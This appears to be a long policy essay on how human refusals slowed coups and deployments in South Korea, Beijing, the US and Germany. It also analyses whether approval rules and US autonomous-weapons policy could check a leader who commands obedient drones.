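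Many soldiers didn't know enough to make a choice. Commanders had told them to expect trouble with North Korea, and some learned of martial law from the news. Much of the evidence about motives comes from people who expected to be prosecuted, so they had good reason to say they had acted on conscience even if they had only been confused. But the courts also heard from witnesses on the other side and still concluded that the troops had held back.

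### The verdicts and the appeals

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025. On February 19, 2026, a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years. Both sides disputed Yoon's sentence. The special counsel, an independent prosecutor, asked the appeal court for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). The appeal court will rule on January 26, 2027. One conviction became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included denying ministers their right to deliberate.

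Courts have also punished officers well below the president:

| Officer | Post in December 2024 | Sentence at first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of counterintelligence | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Head of the Capital Defense Command | 15 years |
| Moon Sang-ho | Head of defence intelligence | 12 years |
| Kim Hyun-tae | Commander of the 707th Special Mission Group | 12 years |
| Park An-su | Army chief and martial law commander | 10 years |
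| Lee Sang-hyun | Commander of the 1st Special Forces Brigade | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Head of the Special Warfare Command | 9 years |

The sentences for the two unit commanders, Kim Hyun-tae and Lee Sang-hyun, come from 윤's *내란 도모 못하도록 경종 울려야”… 법원, ‘계엄 가담’ 김현태 징역 12년 선고* (2026). The other five come from The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

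On October 30, however, a court acquitted eight other officers, including Jeong and the commander of the helicopters that flew troops to the Assembly. According to 최 (2026), in *계엄 전 '햄버거집 회동' 고급 장교 8명, 1심서 전원 무죄*, the court reasoned that a special forces brigadier who sent men to the election commission may have believed his hurried orders were lawful, because an instruction to stop anyone from removing the servers didn't reveal a coup. The special counsel objected that senior officers should have realised what was happening as the night went on. If the court is right, officers in this case carried out the kind of harmless-looking orders that can defeat split command.

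In another trial, prosecutors accused Yoon of having drones flown secretly over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. An appeal court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on December 4, 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The flights probably needed far fewer willing people than occupying parliament did.

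### Why the vote came in time

Two courts have said that both reluctant troops and the public mattered. The Constitutional Court's ruling, which the Korean Culture Center's site reprints in translation as *SPECIAL NOTE*, attributes the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. The judges who sentenced Lee Jin-woo gave the same two reasons for the lack of violence at the Assembly.

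Poor planning also helped the legislators. The order to drag them out came when the session was about to open or had just begun, and the first helicopters had landed less than an hour earlier. Yoon told the appeal court that he had neither the ability nor any plan to seal off the building, according to *사형 구형받은 尹 "내란 아냐" 항변…내년 1월 26일 선고(종합)* (홍 and 이, 2026). He maintains that martial law was only meant to alert the public to a political crisis, a claim that serves his defence and that the Constitutional Court rejected. Still, a better-prepared plotter would have had troops at the Assembly before going on television. The poor planning may itself have resulted from relying on people, because plotters who expect objections have to keep their plan secret, and their troops then arrive late and confused.

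Refusals of airspace access alone delayed the helicopters by 43 minutes. Some accounts blame bad weather, which may also have contributed.

Other observers give most of the credit to civilians. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that South Korea's democratic resilience has never come from institutional design alone, and describes legislators forcing their way past soldiers. In The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*, the Stanford lecturer Daniel Sneider praises civil society for reacting "immediately and massively". Live video made that reaction faster. Lee Jae Myung livestreamed his trip to the Assembly to 70,000 viewers and asked people to join him there. Soldiers also knew from the cameras that the country was watching. In one widely shared clip, a party spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he wasn't ashamed, and he walked away.

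The civilian explanation still depends on the soldiers' restraint, because a sofa and a fire extinguisher can stop special forces only if the soldiers are unwilling to shoot. Their reluctance was probably necessary to end martial law, but it would not have been enough if the legislators had stayed at home. It gave the Assembly time to use its legal power to lift martial law.

### Beijing, June 1989

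In May 1989 China's leaders decided to use the army against protesters occupying Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Refusals delayed the order but did not stop it. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the city because he thought the protests needed a political solution. Other units set out on the night of May 19, but crowds surrounded their trucks, and within days the units had pulled back to the outskirts.

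Over the next two weeks, the leaders replaced Xu, whom a military court later sent to prison for five years, and assembled units from more than ten group armies, roughly 200,000 soldiers by common estimates. On the night of June 3, Xu's former troops shot their way towards the square. Some officers still held back. The 28th Group Army stopped when crowds blocked its route, and many of its soldiers abandoned their vehicles. By the next morning the army had taken the square anyway and killed hundreds, possibly thousands, of civilians across the city.

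Beijing's protesters in 1989 gained far more time than Seoul's legislators did, but no institution used that time to cancel the martial law order. The standing committee of China's legislature had the constitutional power to annul it, and some members tried to call an emergency session. The committee's chairman, Wan Li, publicly supported martial law on May 27, and the committee did not meet in time. China's leaders could also replace a general who refused and send a different army. Yoon had no chance to try again the next night, because the Assembly's vote gave every officer a lawful reason to withdraw.

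Soldiers' refusal is therefore most useful against a leader who is short of time or troops. A machine force would help with both shortages, since it could move at once and wouldn't need two weeks of persuasion after a failed attempt.

### The same night with obedient machines

For each delay in Seoul, the table gives an approval rule that could have caused a similar or longer delay even if Yoon had commanded drones and ground robots that carried out any authentic order from him.

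| Time | What happened in 2024 | With obedient machines | A second approval that restores the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:17–22:27 | Ministers objected, but Yoon went ahead | No change, since he ignored them anyway | Machines stay in their bases until a majority of ministers sign |
| 22:48–23:31 | Airspace officers refused flights without a stated purpose | Software accepts the president's order at once | Armed flights over the capital need a signature from outside the army |
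| 23:04–00:48 | Legislators climbed over the fence | Drones watch and block the whole fence | Any operation at the Assembly needs the speaker's signature |
| 00:36–01:02 | Soldiers did not shoot their way past the barricades | Robots force the doors or threaten to fire | Force against civilians needs a judge's signature |
| About 00:50 | Troops did not carry out the order to drag legislators out | Robots start as soon as the order arrives | Detaining a legislator needs a new signature from both the speaker and a judge |
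| 01:11–04:26 | Troops left before Yoon accepted the vote | Machines stay until he recalls them | The permission to operate ends when the Assembly votes |

Removing the delay in the second row alone might have changed the outcome. The helicopters arrived about 19 minutes after they got permission. If they had received it at 22:48, they would have landed at about 23:07, when many legislators were still outside, and the troops would have had 101 minutes before the session opened instead of about an hour. Drones already stationed in Seoul could have arrived within minutes of the broadcast.

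Machines would not have made every part of the plan easy. The robots of 2026 are poorly suited to carrying struggling people out of a crowded hall, so a plotter might have threatened to shoot them instead. Human police would still have stood at the gates. But Yoon didn't need to remove anyone if his machines could keep the number of legislators in the chamber at 150 or fewer, and a locked door and a few armed drones in the corridor might have been enough to do that.

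Some of the approvals in the table would have held much better than others. Ministers are the weakest key holders, because the president appoints them. When Yoon reportedly spoke of declaring martial law at a dinner in March 2024, his defence minister, Shin Won-sik, opposed it. By September Yoon had moved Shin to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, a friend from his old school. If the defence minister had held the second key, Yoon would have replaced the key holder three months before declaring martial law. Requiring a cabinet majority would have been somewhat better, since most ministers objected that night, but a president who knew about the rule could have appointed ministers who would approve.

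The airspace officers were not independent either, since they worked for Lee Jin-woo, who was part of the plan. They never claimed a right to stop it. They asked what the flights were for because their procedure required a purpose, and that question delayed the operation longer than most acts of conscience did. An approval rule could likewise require a purpose and destination for every request, which would also help honest officers recognise an illegal order.

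The speaker is a better key holder because the Assembly elects the speaker and the president can't dismiss them. But Woo, the speaker at the time, was on the plotters' list of 14 people to locate for possible arrest, along with party leaders and a former chief justice. If a missing signature counted as a refusal, arresting the speaker wouldn't unlock the drones, but it would give the plotters a chance to force the speaker to sign. If a judge also had to sign, the plotters would have to find and coerce two people in different places. In Seoul, even a delay until 01:02, when the Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law, would have been enough.

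Such a rule would make it harder for South Korea to respond to a real emergency. North Korean commandos came within a few hundred metres of the presidential residence in 1968, and a similar raid on the Assembly today might kill or trap the speaker in the first minutes. The country could exempt defence against foreign aircraft and missiles, and could name deputies in other cities who would sign if the speaker could not be reached. It would also have to decide whether the president's word was enough to establish that the attackers were North Korean, since Yoon's commanders told their soldiers to expect that kind of threat.

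Rules about the capital would not have covered the flights over Pyongyang two months earlier either. If North Korea had retaliated, Yoon would have had a real emergency to show the ministers, the speaker and the judge, and they might have signed. Secret operations that could start a war therefore also need a second approval, from someone who would ask why the president wanted them.

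## Consent from states, courts and parliaments: the US National Guard and the German armed forces

South Korea's parliament could cancel martial law, but nobody outside the executive had to agree before the troops set out. Some democracies do require such agreement. A German government needs a vote in parliament before it sends armed troops abroad, and an American president sometimes needs a governor's consent to deploy soldiers in a city. American courts can also stop a deployment, though usually only after it has begun.

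### The National Guard's two commanders

Each American state has a National Guard, a mostly part-time force that the governor can call out after a flood or a riot. The governor stays in command even when the federal government pays for a mission under Title 32 of the US Code. Under Title 10, the president "federalises" the Guard and takes over command, leaving the governor with no authority over those troops.

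What the troops may do also depends on who commands them. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars federal forces from enforcing civilian law unless the constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Protect Democracy's *Understanding the National Guard* explains that the act binds Guard members once the president has federalised them, but not while a governor commands them. A president with a friendly governor can therefore get troops who are freer to act as police. But one state can't lawfully send Title 32 troops into another that objects.

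Section 12406 of Title 10 is one of two laws that let a president take control of the National Guard from an unwilling governor. It applies when there is a foreign invasion, a rebellion or the danger of either, or when the president cannot execute federal law "with the regular forces" (Somin, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*).

The Insurrection Act is broader because it covers the regular army as well as the Guard and lifts the Posse Comitatus Act's ban. One part requires a request from the state. Under the others, the president can act alone if he judges that rebellion or obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or that a state is failing to protect people's constitutional rights. Congress doesn't have to vote, and deployments have no time limit. *The Insurrection Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2022)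 calls the law vague but "not a blank check". Since the 1960s, executive-branch lawyers have understood it to apply only in narrow cases, such as when a state asks for help or a court order needs enforcing. This custom is not in the Act's text, and a panellist quoted in Brookings' *Domestic Deployments After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) suggested that Congress write it into law.

Governors once had a stronger veto. In 1952 Congress required their consent before the Guard could go on active duty outside an emergency. In the mid-1980s some governors used this power against the president's foreign policy by refusing to let their troops train in Central America. Congress responded in 1986 by barring governors from withholding consent because they objected to a foreign mission's purpose or location, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the change in 1990.

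### Los Angeles and Chicago

On June 7, 2025, President Donald Trump federalised part of the California National Guard in response to protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. He called up about 4,000 Guard members in all and sent 700 Marines. Governor Gavin Newsom objected. No president had deployed a state's Guard without the governor's permission since 1965, according to Fortune (2025).

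District judge Charles Breyer ordered Trump to return the Guard to Newsom on June 12. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked the order the same day, according to JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit blocks removal of California National Guard from federal control*. A week later, in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously let Trump keep control while the case continued. They held that courts could review Trump's decision but should give it great deference. They also rejected the argument that Newsom had to agree to it, as Turley (2025) noted in *Ninth Circuit Rules for Trump on National Guard Deployment*.

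Breyer ruled against the government again in September, this time because the troops had violated the Posse Comitatus Act. By then most of them had gone home. On October 23, 2026, 503 days after the call-up, the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that it had been unlawful. According to *Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump's National Guard Deployment to LA Was Unlawful* (2026), the majority found that the claim of a rebellion fell outside a "range of honest judgment". The dissenting judge thought the court shouldn't have ruled, because the government had wanted to drop its appeal.

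The courts prevented President Trump from deploying National Guard troops in Chicago. Trump federalised 300 members of the Illinois Guard on October 4, 2025, and members of the Texas Guard the next day. A district judge blocked the deployment on October 9. The appeals court let Trump keep command of the troops but didn't let him deploy them, and the government asked the Supreme Court to intervene on October 17. The Court refused on December 23, by six votes to three.

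| City | Start of deployment | Guard troops | First ruling against it | While the appeals continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | June 7, 2025 | About 4,000 | After 5 days | Troops stayed |
| Chicago | October 4, 2025 | 300 from Illinois, plus others from Texas | After 5 days | Courts blocked the deployment |
| Washington | August 11, 2025 | About 5,000 at the peak | After 101 days | Troops stayed |

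The first judges in the Los Angeles and Chicago cases ruled equally quickly. The main difference was which side had to wait during the appeals. The Supreme Court took 67 days to decide the Illinois case, but this did the state little harm because the troops were not on the streets. In California, each month of delay helped the president.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) depended on the meaning of "regular forces" in a law that lets the president federalise the National Guard when he is "unable" to enforce federal law with those forces. The government said the term meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents, but the majority thought it probably meant the regular military. On that reading, a president can be "unable" to enforce the law with the military only where the military may lawfully enforce it, and the Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids that.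 The government had named no exception that applied in Illinois, so Trump probably couldn't federalise the Guard there. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that both sides had originally agreed on the civilian meaning and that the Court had raised the military one itself.

The order was preliminary. It did not address the Insurrection Act or decide how far courts may review a president's findings. In January 2026 Trump threatened to invoke that act in Minnesota, according to States United's *Sharing the Facts About the Insurrection Act*. In November there was still disagreement about whether judges should defer to him if he does. Braver (2026) argued that month in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* that any court deciding the matter must examine the law's history.

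Trump announced on December 31, 2025 that he was ending the deployments in Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland, where a judge had also blocked him. The remaining federalised troops left in January, according to American Oversight. He could have defied the courts, which have no troops and rely on Justice Department marshals to enforce their orders. A ruling against an automated force would also depend on the president choosing to obey it, unless the weapons needed a court's signature to keep operating.

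### Washington, where no governor can refuse

An executive coup would most likely take place in the capital, where outside consent is weakest. Washington has no governor, and the president commands its National Guard directly. In August 2025, Trump declared a crime emergency, deployed the city's Guard and brought in Guard units from the states.

Judge Jia Cobb ruled in November 2025 that the National Guard deployment in Washington illegally intruded on local officials' authority over policing. An appeals court suspended her ruling in December, finding that the president might have "a unique power" in the capital. The court heard arguments ten months later, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026), and had not decided by November 5, 2026. The government has meanwhile extended the mission until January 2029. ABC News'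 *Washington grapples with a National Guard deployment extended until 2029* (2026) puts the estimated cost at $1.4 billion.

State governors can still withhold their own troops. In June, Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, threatened to pull hers out of Washington, D.C., if they worked for a Trump task force (Lonsdorf 2026, *Michigan governor threatens to pull troops from D.C*). By late September, eleven states had withdrawn troops, but Louisiana was sending more and almost 3,000 remained in the city (Brown 2026, *Nearly 3,000 Guard Troops Remain in D.C. as Louisiana Sends More*). In November, a city council member asked five newly elected governors to bring home another 628 troops (Blair 2026, *Brooke Pinto calls on 5 incoming governors*).

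These governors are independent of the president, but he doesn't need any particular one of them. If he wants 3,000 troops and each of 50 governors could lend 500, any six governors are enough, so blocking the deployment would take 45 refusals. The power to keep troops out of a state is a much stronger veto than the power to withhold them, because one governor can block a deployment to that state without the agreement of the other 49.

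There may be no check when a state's governor supports a deployment. Tennessee's and Louisiana's Republican governors supported deployments in Memphis and New Orleans under Title 32, which avoided the dispute over federalisation. The New Orleans deployment involved up to 350 troops and ended in August 2026 after eight months (Slayton, 2026, *National Guard ends eight-month deployment to New Orleans*). Oversight also requires information that the public often lacks. Voss, in *Tracking Domestic Deployments of the U.S. Military*, finds that records of troop numbers, legal authority and operational limits are often incomplete.

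### Germany's vote before deployment

The German government must obtain the consent of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, before it sends armed forces into action abroad. The constitution doesn't explicitly state this rule. The Federal Constitutional Court inferred it on July 12, 1994, in cases about German forces in Somalia, over Bosnia and in the Adriatic. IALANA (2015), the lawyers' association against nuclear arms, notes that the rule covers UN peacekeeping as well as combat. It doesn't cover humanitarian aid if the soldiers stay out of armed operations.

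The Bundestag's *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), a statute of March 18, 2005, sets out the procedure. Only the government can propose a mission, and the Bundestag can accept or reject the proposal but not amend it. The proposal must state the task, the area, the maximum number of soldiers, the duration and the cost. Small missions, such as a reconnaissance team armed only for self-defence, are approved automatically unless members ask for a debate within seven days. The Bundestag can recall troops at any time, according to the University of Göttingen's outline of the law.

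When danger is imminent, the government can deploy the armed forces before parliament consents. It must then bring the matter to parliament immediately and withdraw the forces if parliament demands it. According to a later judgment, reprinted in the journal Blätter, this exception protects Germany's ability to defend itself and meet its obligations to its allies. Rescues are also exempt from prior consent while a public debate would endanger the people waiting for help.

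The emergency exception became important in February 2011, when two German military aircraft carrying armed soldiers flew 132 people out of Libya. The government never asked the Bundestag to approve the operation. The Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2015) held that the requirement for parliamentary approval applied to such missions, but that the government did not need approval afterwards for an emergency operation that had ended before parliament could consider it.

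A government can also avoid a vote by denying that a mission counts as an armed deployment. In 2003, just before and during the invasion of Iraq, German crews flew in NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey without the Bundestag's approval. The Constitutional Court refused to intervene at the time. In May 2008, five years after the flights ended, it ruled that the government should have sought the Bundestag's approval.

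### What the votes can and can't show

The Bundestag appears never to have rejected a government's request to deploy troops. One reason is that the chancellor normally leads the parliamentary majority. The chancellor can't dismiss members of parliament, but many belong to the chancellor's party and depend on its success.

In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted to make as many as 3,900 soldiers available for the American-led campaign against terrorism. Some members of his coalition objected, so he combined the decision with a vote of confidence in his government. He won by 336 votes to 326, two more than he needed. The main opposition parties supported the deployment but voted against Schröder, while some coalition members who opposed it voted yes to keep the government in office. The result is therefore a poor measure of how many members wanted to send the troops.

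The rule may still have an effect despite the unbroken record of approvals. Ministers can drop a mission they expect parliament to reject, or reduce its size and risks before asking, and neither is recorded as a defeat. But anyone designing a similar vote for an autonomous force shouldn't count on a governing party to stop its own leader. Requiring some opposition votes would make the check more independent, but would also let the opposition obstruct lawful missions.

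The rule also covers only missions abroad. At home, the constitution permits the armed forces to fight organised, armed insurgents if the police can't cope, but they must stop if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, demands it. The chancellor doesn't control the Bundesrat, so this check is more independent than the vote on foreign missions, but it applies only after the troops have deployed.

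A similar parliamentary power failed in the Weimar Republic. The president could use the army to restore order but had to stop if parliament demanded it. On July 20, 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used the president's emergency powers to remove the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state, and the army took control of Berlin. Parliament couldn't demand a stop, because the president had dissolved it in June and the election was 11 days away. Prussia went to court and partly won after 97 days, but its ministers never regained real power.

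### Which check could stop a force that deploys in minutes

Five days was fast for a court, but far too slow for the court veto that Forethought suggests, unless the drones had to wait for the ruling. Prior approval doesn't depend on a fast response, because drones that need parliament's consent stay in their bases while its members debate or if parliament can't meet.

Germany's emergency exception would remove much of this protection if a country applied it to machines. Under the 2015 judgment, an operation that ends before parliament can act needs no later approval. A drone force might finish most of its operations before then. The government would still have to show that the danger had been urgent, but a court might take years to decide whether that was true. A safer exception would name places and targets, such as missiles crossing the border, instead of relying on the government's view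 of what is urgent.

German mandates resemble the permissions that key holders could sign in advance for drones. The government can act as quickly as it likes within the area, troop numbers and dates the Bundestag has approved, and needs another vote only to exceed them.

The German statute might not cover such weapons, because it defines an armed deployment by the involvement of German soldiers. The Bundestag's research service gives two reasons for parliament's role: the danger to soldiers' lives and the risk that a mission will escalate. If drones crossed a border without any soldiers, only the risk of escalation would remain, and a government could argue that it didn't need a vote. The Obama administration argued similarly in 2011 that the American role in the air campaign in Libya didn't amount to "hostilities" requiring approval from Congress, partly because American forces faced little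 danger. A law for autonomous forces would need to define a deployment by the use of weapons as well as the involvement of soldiers.

### The case that outside consent weakens defence

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result in the Illinois case on narrower grounds, described a hypothetical emergency in which the majority's reasoning could cost lives. A mob outside a federal courthouse in Philadelphia threatens to attack the judges. The local police are outnumbered, and the regular army can't arrive in time. Under the majority's reading of Section 12406, the president presumably can't federalise nearby Guard units. The governor could still send the same units, but the president would have no quick remedy under that section if the governor sympathised with the mob.

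Governors have abused their control of the Guard. In 1957 Orval Faubus of Arkansas used it to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, in defiance of a federal court. President Dwight Eisenhower put the Guard under federal control and sent in regular troops to escort the students. If Eisenhower had needed Faubus's consent, Faubus could have protected racial segregation by refusing. This is a strong argument against giving a local leader the only veto. Needing a judge's consent probably wouldn't have stopped Eisenhower, because he was enforcing a court's decision.

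Allies may also doubt that they can rely on a country whose parliament can keep its soldiers at home. The problem is greatest in shared units, such as NATO's surveillance aircraft, because the other members can't easily replace the missing crews. Germany withdrew its crew members from some of these flights in March 2011, when NATO began operations over Libya. The government made that decision, but a vote in parliament could have had the same effect. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Fortentwicklung der parlamentarischen Beteiligung* (2016), a reform bill that never became law, came from a commission that had studied how to protect parliament's rights as allied forces became more integrated. In *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes*, a commission at a Hamburg peace research institute argued for strengthening those rights, against the doubts of a former defence minister.

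Germany has a separate procedure for an attack on its own territory. The Bundestag can declare a "state of defence" by a two-thirds vote with the Bundesrat's consent, and the Bundestag's research service notes that the declaration also authorises deployment at home and abroad. A smaller joint committee can act if the Bundestag can't meet. If an armed attack has begun and none of these bodies can act immediately, the constitution treats the declaration as having taken effect when the attack started. This answers much of the objection about speed, but a leader could still use a false alarm to avoid the vote.

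A limit on one force can also encourage a leader to use another. Kavanaugh warned that the Illinois decision could lead presidents to send the regular military instead of the Guard, because presidents claim an inherent power to use it to protect federal property. In *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, McCord (2026) proposes replacing the current laws on domestic deployment with a single statute that has enforceable limits and judicial review. For autonomous weapons, such a statute would also have to cover the police and border agencies, since a president who couldn't get approval to use the army's drones might use those agencies' drones instead.

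## American rules on autonomous weapons: who must approve them

The main American rule on autonomous weapons requires several senior officials to approve a new type of weapon before the armed forces can use it. After that, orders to use it pass down the ordinary chain of command. Unlike in Germany, where the Bundestag votes on particular missions, nobody outside that chain has to agree to the orders.

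### Three approvals for each new weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three officials to all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must all approve it.

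The reviewers check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon operates only within the time and area its commander intends, that it resists tampering, and that lawyers have reviewed it. In Torges's terms, most of these checks concern integrity of command. The directive guards against "unauthorized parties", which do not include a president who orders drones into the capital.

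Several kinds of system don't need the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment, which could include jamming

The directive does not cover unarmed drones. These exemptions are reasonable if the main worry is that a machine will attack the wrong target by itself, but less reassuring if the worry is a coup. One operator who selected a target for each of a hundred drones would be using semi-autonomous weapons. Unarmed drones could block the entrances to a parliament while an exempt jammer cut off its phones.

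In cases of urgent military need, any of the three reviewers can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review, which lets two officials clear a weapon that would normally need three approvals. The president nominates all these officials and can dismiss them, so none of them is independent of the president.

Outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or officials had waived it. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that in January 2023 an official declined to say whether any particular weapon had undergone the review since then.

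Reviewers also need staff who understand the technology. The directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, but the division that helps teach the responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The article covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Four of the ten project officials surveyed said their requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, though this is a small sample because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects.

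### Who decides how the weapons are used

The directive leaves the use of approved weapons to the combatant commanders, who answer to the president through the defense secretary. The commanders must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and use each weapon as it was designed and approved to be used. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command".

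The directive doesn't limit how many weapons one person may command. If the three reviewers approve a drone and the army buys 10,000 of them, a general who needs 3,000 to hold the capital doesn't have to ask the reviewers before sending them there.

The directive's closest thing to a check on use is its requirement for a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those the reviewers approved. A drone approved for attacking tanks abroad would probably need another review before it could police a city at home. But the commander has to recognise this and ask for the review, because the drone has no built-in check. If the reviewers had already approved the drone for use in American cities, the commander could send any number of them there without another review.

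That list does not include a change in the number of people who control the weapons. In Davidson's scenario, someone orders thousands of separately commanded drone groups to be merged into one interface. If the drones kept the same targets and missions, the merger might not require a new review, even though it would remove thousands of people from the chain of command.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) points out that people still tend to apply the directive to drones and overlook the software that assigns their targets. In Ukraine and Russia, a typical strike by one small drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. Software that assigns targets to thousands of drones could replace most of those people. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets.

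This would extend the review to the part of the system that concentrates control. But CSIS also wants the United States to adopt such software faster and to build a single system that works with every service's drones. It criticises the services for each building their own. That duplication is wasteful, but it means nobody can currently direct all the services' drones from one screen.

### The June 2026 memorandum

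On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

The memorandum defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The word "lawful" gives a weapon or an officer some basis for rejecting an illegal order, but the memorandum doesn't give anyone outside the chain the power to decide what is lawful. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable AI that the military depends on, which rules out a supplier as a key holder.

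The deadline was September 3, but by early December there was no public sign of a revised directive, so the 2023 text was still the latest version outsiders could examine. The public debate before the deadline was mostly about accidents and civilian deaths. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June to ask how the new version would prevent harm from autonomous weapons, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he thought Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions about force into law.

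### What Congress has proposed

The most important proposals are in the defence act for fiscal year 2027. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would write the existing review into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it with a new directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, but this requirement would not cover a coup in which the drones obeyed every order.

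The House Armed Services Committee's text includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and an update to the policy on autonomous systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the text did not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons.

One part of the House version does go further than the directive. It would extend the rules to AI that recommends targets or plans operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise. Planners can recognise an illegal operation before any order reaches a soldier, so replacing them with software removes another group of people who might object or warn someone.

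Senators have also introduced several separate bills. Nearly all require some form of human control, but none fully defines it, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would prohibit three uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons (*AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager*, Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026). Gizmodo reported that Senator Adam Schiff's would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do, require detailed records and protect whistleblowers.

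| Proposal | What it would mainly create | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill | Approval of weapons by several officials, a human decision and a reporting duty | Committee approved it in June; not law |
| House defence bill | A reporting duty, plus new Pentagon rules on planning software | House passed its bill in July; not law |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | Testing and certification of weapons | Largely included in the Senate committee's bill |
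| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | A human decision and a duty to keep records | Not law |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | A human decision | Not law |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | A human decision, with more review of doubtful AI outputs | Not law |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | A human decision | Partly included in the Senate committee's bill |
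| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly and Cotton) | A duty to study how AI affects soldiers' skills | Included in the Senate committee's bill |

On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include such safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and members would have to reintroduce it.

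None of the main requirements in the table gives anyone outside the chain of command a veto over an order. The human who has the final say under Schiff's bill could be the general who is planning the coup. The bill's whistleblower protection might help more. In the earlier example of a general who needs 30 officers, if legal protection raised each officer's chance of exposing the plot from 5% to 10%, the chance that nobody exposes it would fall from 21% to about 4%. The effect would probably be smaller, because legal protection would do little to reassure an officer who expects the coup to succeed.

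### One headquarters for drones

While Congress debates these rules, the Pentagon is bringing its drone programmes together. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would consolidate these programmes further. Under a November 30 memo, according to Vincent, the command should reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, and the Pentagon should send the president its choice of commander by January 7.

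Creating the command requires legislation, so Congress could attach conditions, such as a limit on how many drones its commander may direct. But the memo says that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This could let the Pentagon set up much of the headquarters without accepting any conditions.

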